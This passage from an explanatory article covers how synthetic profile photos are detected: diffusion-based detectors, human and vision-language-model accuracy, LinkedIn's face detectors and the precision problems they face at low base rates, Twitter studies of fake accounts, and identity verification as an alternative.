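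Detectors also still use reconstruction error, but now with a diffusion model in place of PCA or a small autoencoder. As in 2023, the model should rebuild synthetic images more accurately than real ones. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, explain why this gets harder as generators improve. Rebuilding an image with a diffusion model involves some randomness, which adds to the error for both kinds of image. If the generator is good enough, it can also rebuild a real photo almost perfectly, so nearly all the remaining error is random.

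Qi and colleagues solve this by rebuilding the image twice. If x is the original, x′ the first reconstruction and x″ the second, they calculate |x − x′| − |x′ − x″| at each pixel. The random parts of the two differences should roughly cancel out if they are similar. This leaves almost nothing for a synthetic image, but for a real photo it leaves the small part that the model could not reproduce. The researchers report improvements of around 20% to 30% over the best earlier detector.

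### People and general-purpose AI models

How well people do depends heavily on which images they see. The 1,667 adults in Kim and colleagues' study were right 85% of the time, but the 165 people in Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) averaged only 54%. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, and the synthetic ones came from Midjourney.

Faces from newer generators are not always harder for people to detect, either. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators, ranging from StyleGAN2 to GPT-5's image generator. Accuracy varied strongly between generators, but not simply with their age. Stable Diffusion 3.5 often made skin too smooth, a flaw that Guo and colleagues saw much less often in GPT-5's faces. Teaching people about such flaws improved their accuracy in most cases, and the 342 who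 took another test five months later showed no significant decline.

Kim and colleagues also tested their portraits on 19 vision-language models, general-purpose AI models that accept images as well as text. The real photos came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, and ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 made synthetic versions of the same people in July 2025. Each model saw four labelled examples and then judged 66 real and 132 synthetic portraits, one at a time. The table shows four of the models' results on the adult portraits. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of synthetic portraits and the share of real photos that a model identified correctly.

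| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 20 to 69 | 84.7% | 14.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 64.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 58.3% |

Adults in their 20s averaged 88.5%, and those in their 60s averaged 65.9%. None of the 14 models that Kim and colleagues tested in June 2026 clearly beat the youngest group. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly beat that group in July, and so did Claude Fable 5 when the researchers averaged its results over five other sets of labelled examples.

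The choice of examples mattered a lot. Over six rounds with different examples, the models changed their answer at least once for about a quarter of the portraits, though some of this was random variation. GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 84.5% in one round. The models may have seen some of the real photos before, since Flickr-Faces-HQ is public.

For screening profile photos, the false positive rate matters more than balanced accuracy. Claude Fable 5 caught every synthetic portrait but wrongly flagged 15 of the 66 real photos, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged only one. Each mistake changes the rate by 1.5 percentage points, so the test is too small to show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would meet the 1% and 0.5% limits the LinkedIn team set for its own detectors.

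## What a photo detector can do on a large platform

### What LinkedIn put into use

In October 2022 LinkedIn announced that it was checking new profile photos with a deep-learning model. The company said the model would help it remove fake accounts "before they have a chance to reach our members", Computer Weekly reported. LinkedIn also planned to add warnings to risky messages, such as those asking a member to move the conversation to another platform.

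Mundra and colleagues write in a footnote that their June 2023 method is "not used to take action on any LinkedIn members", though some press coverage presented it as LinkedIn's new detector.

The 2024 paper is harder to interpret. In one footnote, Porcile and colleagues write that they describe an older model that LinkedIn had used in operation and since replaced. They could report the results only because the model was no longer in use. In another, they write that the model is not used to take action on any members.

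Both footnotes can be true if the second refers only to the time of writing. Alternatively, LinkedIn may have run the model, for example to collect statistics, without ever restricting an account because of its score. It is also unclear how this model relates to the one announced in October 2022. It could be a later version, but it can't be exactly the same one, because the team drew its real photos from uploads up to 1 December 2022.

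Neither paper gives the cut-off LinkedIn used in practice, how many accounts it flagged, or how many of those belonged to real people. The published scores come from test sets, and a detector can perform very differently on a whole platform.

### Why most flagged photos could be real

Precision is the share of flagged photos that are synthetic. It depends on the detector's two error rates and on how common synthetic photos are. LinkedIn's share of synthetic photos is not publicly known, so this example assumes 0.05%, which is close to an estimate for Twitter in 2023.

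Out of a million photos, 500 would then be synthetic and 999,500 real. The 2023 detector, at its best, would flag 99.6% of the synthetic photos, or 498, and 1% of the real ones, or 9,995. Its precision would be 498 / (498 + 9,995), or about 4.7%, so it would flag about 20 real photos for every synthetic one. The 2024 detector, with rates of 98% and 0.5%, would flag 490 synthetic and about 4,998 real photos, for a precision of 8.9%.

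In general, if s is the share of photos that are synthetic:

precision = (true positive rate × s) / (true positive rate × s + false positive rate × (1 − s))

The table shows how much the result depends on s. The figures are optimistic because they apply each detector's test scores to all synthetic photos, and both detectors did badly on photos from some generators.

| Share of synthetic photos | Precision of the 2023 detector | Precision of the 2024 detector |
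|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.7% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

Mundra and colleagues warn that even a small rate of false alarms can be prohibitive on a major network.

One remedy is a stricter cut-off. For 90% of the flagged photos in the example to be synthetic, the 2023 detector would have to still catch 498 synthetic ones while wrongly flagging only about 55 real ones, or 1 in 18,000. Measuring a rate that low takes a very large test set. At that rate, the 13,750 real photos that Porcile and colleagues used for testing would produce less than one false alarm on average.

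A platform can also use the detector where synthetic photos are more common, such as on new accounts or accounts that look suspicious for other reasons.

### Two studies of Twitter

Yang and colleagues had the same problem with real data. Their eye-position measure flagged 1,181 accounts. Both reviewers judged only 113 of these likely to have GAN faces, including 54 they considered highly likely because of clear flaws. The measure's precision was therefore between 4.6% and 9.6%, about the same as in the example.

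The 54 to 113 accounts make up 0.021% to 0.044% of the 254,275 in the sample, all active on 1 June 2023. At those rates, 8,537 to 17,864 accounts would have had GAN faces on a day in 2022 with about 40 million active users. Yang and colleagues call this a lower bound because they counted a picture only if both reviewers agreed, and their method can miss stretched or tilted faces.

Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, checked 14,989,385 Twitter profile pictures from March 2023. They discarded the 57% in which their software found no face or only a small one, then scored the rest with a neural network. They had trained the network on faces from This Person Does Not Exist, which they uploaded to Twitter and downloaded again so that the images went through the same processing as real profile pictures.

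The general-purpose detector that the LinkedIn team used for comparison reached an AUC of 94.7 on the original files but only 72.8 after Twitter had processed them.

To choose a cut-off, Ricker and colleagues took a random tenth of the pictures and labelled the 1,000 highest-scoring ones by hand. They judged 725 synthetic and 185 real, and were unsure about 90. With the cut-off that worked best on half of the labelled pictures, the network flagged 7,723 of the nearly 15 million, or 0.052%.

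In the other half, only 1.4% of the flagged pictures were real. If that rate holds for the whole collection, the network wrongly flagged about 108 of the 15 million pictures, so a detector can be precise even when synthetic photos are rare. But the 1.4% excludes the 90 uncertain pictures, and Ricker and colleagues had tailored the network to faces from a single website.

They also tried Yang and colleagues' measure on their own collection. It missed 440 generated faces that were out of alignment, equal to about 6% of the number their network had flagged. Cropping or similar editing, the main weakness of LinkedIn's 2023 method, therefore did happen in practice, though apparently not often. (Ricker and colleagues put the share of false alarms in Yang and colleagues' study at 85.86%. They seem to have counted the 54 clearest cases twice, and the correct range is 90.4% to 95.4%.)

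### What the accounts did

Yang and colleagues also studied 1,420 fake accounts with GAN faces, which they and a Twitter user had found between November 2022 and January 2024. The largest group, 1,066 accounts, reposted messages from the same popular accounts, including those of Elon Musk, Fox News, the US president and an anime distributor. The purpose of the reposting is unclear. Another 246 replied to strangers with fabricated screenshots of Musk's posts that led to scam websites. A group of 67 used ChatGPT to write replies, which was evident from phrases such as "as an AI language model". The proportions may not be typical, because the accounts were not a random sample.

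Ricker and colleagues compared their 7,723 accounts with synthetic faces to others from the same collection. More than half of the synthetic-face accounts had opened in 2023, less than three months before the researchers collected the pictures, compared with 6% of the other accounts. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52% of the synthetic-face accounts but only 5% of a comparison group of the same size.

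Many of these accounts belonged to coordinated networks. In one cluster of 1,579 accounts, almost all were created within five days in February 2023, and 95% had exactly 106 followers. They mentioned other users in meaningless English sentences that ended with the same Chinese hashtag, and 99% used a picture that also appeared on another account in the set. Twitter could probably have found this cluster without a GAN detector, by comparing creation dates, follower counts and pictures.

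### Synthetic photos on real accounts, and real photos on fake ones

Ricker and colleagues point out that a generated picture does not prove that an account is fake. This matters more now that people can upload a few selfies to an AI service and get back a studio-style portrait. The portrait is synthetic, but the member exists and may look much like it, so a platform could punish an honest person even when the detector is right about the photo.

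Because it covers only GAN faces, the 2023 method is less likely to flag AI headshots of real people than detectors that also cover diffusion models. An ordinary StyleGAN face shows nobody in particular, so members who want to be recognised have little reason to use one, though some might for privacy. Neither LinkedIn paper reports a test on AI headshots of real people, so their false positive rates apply only to ordinary profile photos.

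Fake accounts can also have real photos. Some scammers create batches of recruiter profiles with copied photos and similar details, according to TechSpot's *This guy has spent two years hunting fake job listings on LinkedIn* (2026). Others take over dormant accounts. Even a perfect detector of synthetic faces would not flag the copied photos, and a stolen account may still have its owner's real photo, connections and work history.

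### LinkedIn's rules and removals

LinkedIn calls itself a "real-identity platform" in its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), a report on its compliance with an EU code. Members must use their real or preferred professional names, and LinkedIn bans fake accounts. It also bans synthetic or manipulated media that show a person saying or doing something they did not, unless whoever shares the media clearly discloses that they are fake or altered.

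Neither rule depends on how somebody made a profile photo. An account for an invented salesperson breaks the ban on fake accounts even if it uses a copied photograph, and a real member's AI headshot does not obviously break either rule. LinkedIn therefore needs to know whether the person is real, which a photo detector can't establish.

Fraud Blocker, an anti-fraud company, compiled the fake-account figures from LinkedIn's transparency reports. The table compares the first half of 2019 with the first half of 2025.

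| Fake accounts | January to June 2019 | January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at registration | 19.5 million | 61.2 million |
| Restricted before any member reported them | 2.0 million | 22.2 million |
| Restricted after a report | 67,400 | 385,900 |

The number of fake accounts that LinkedIn caught almost quadrupled, from 21.6 million to 83.8 million. Because the figures exclude the fake accounts it missed, the increase could come from more fake accounts, better detection or both. The figures also don't show how many of the accounts had a synthetic photo, or any photo.

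LinkedIn detected 46% more inauthentic activity in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, according to Social Media Today (2026), which took the number from the company's EU disclosures. LinkedIn has also been acting against automated comments, so the increase does not measure fake profiles alone.

LinkedIn grew from more than 900 million members in 2023 to 1.3 billion in 2026, or by roughly 60 million every six months. In the first half of 2025, it stopped about as many fake accounts at registration, so perhaps half of all attempts to join were fake. If even a few per cent of new accounts come with a GAN face, a detector would be far more precise at sign-up than on established members' profiles, where the base rate is lower. But LinkedIn may stop many fake accounts before anyone uploads a photo.

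### Verifying people instead of photos

LinkedIn also asks members to prove who they are. In September 2026, it said it had more than 115 million verified members, with another 75 verifying every minute. Verified members make up only about 9% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion members, so a missing verification is weak evidence that a profile is fake.

*LinkedIn rolls out new tools to combat fake profiles and work histories* (Sunil, 2026) also covers the tools the company announced at the same time. Members can now confirm that they worked or studied with someone. According to *LinkedIn додає нові інструменти для боротьби з фальшивими профілями*, a Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), they must be verified themselves, have been connected to the person for at least a year and use two-factor login.

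Companies also get more control over who can appear as an employee. The Stanford researchers who found RingCentral's invented sales staff had suggested something similar in 2022. Such checks work whatever the source of the photo, but they are weaker against stolen accounts, because the real owner may have already verified the profile.

### Farid's case for detection

In the 2024 paper, Farid and his LinkedIn co-authors describe the aim of detecting fake faces as "mitigation – but not elimination". Most defences will stop the average forger, though a sufficiently skilled one will probably get past them. With each new detector, a convincing fake takes more time and money to make. The researchers also argue that a successful defence needs many techniques that look for different flaws, because getting past all of them is much harder than getting past one.

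A combination can also reduce false alarms. Suppose a platform flags a photo only if both LinkedIn detectors flag it, and suppose the detectors' mistakes are unrelated. Together they would catch 97.6% of the synthetic photos and wrongly flag 0.005% of the real ones. In the earlier example, precision would rise to about 91%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because an unusual photo may well confuse both detectors. Other evidence, such as hundreds of accounts opening on the same day, is less likely to fail on the same photos.

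If a platform flags a photo only when every detection technique classifies it as fake, a forger needs to fool only one of them. Flagging a photo when any one technique classifies it as fake makes forgers' work harder, but the false alarms from each technique add up. A platform can compromise by combining the techniques' scores and asking staff to review the doubtful cases.

In the 2023 paper, Farid and his co-authors call the regularities in StyleGAN faces "a gift to forensic researchers" and suggest that developers of image generators add such features on purpose before wide release. One method is to put an invisible watermark in the training images, so that the generator learns to reproduce it in everything it makes. They acknowledge that this would not be foolproof. It also can't help with generators that people have already downloaded, and an honest member's AI headshot would contain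 the same mark as a fake recruiter's portrait.

LinkedIn already puts a "Cr" icon on images and videos with Content Credentials, a standard record of where a file came from and whether someone used AI to make or edit it. For AI-generated files, this works only if the generator adds the record and nobody removes it before the upload. Platforms also have to act on such records. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested hundreds of synthetic images and videos in 2025 and found that platforms frequently failed to label them.

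### Whether detectors can keep up

Yang and colleagues are less confident about detection. They also want better detectors but warn that researchers may struggle to keep up with new generators. Among other measures, they suggest that platforms ask users for evidence of authenticity before showing their posts to a wide audience. Ricker and colleagues likewise consider detecting every kind of generated image an open problem, especially after a platform has processed the files.

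Older detectors perform poorly on the generators of 2025 and 2026, which supports these doubts, since forgers can use a new generator freely until a platform retrains its detector. Identity verification avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which program made the profile photo. But it takes effort from members and requires them to trust the platform with personal information, while a detector can scan every photo without requiring anything from members.

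A platform could use a photo detector to decide which members to ask for identity verification, instead of suspending accounts based on a score. In the example with a million photos, the 2023 detector would still flag 9,995 real ones, but the platform would ask their owners to verify their identity. Members without a suitable document would need another way to prove who they are.
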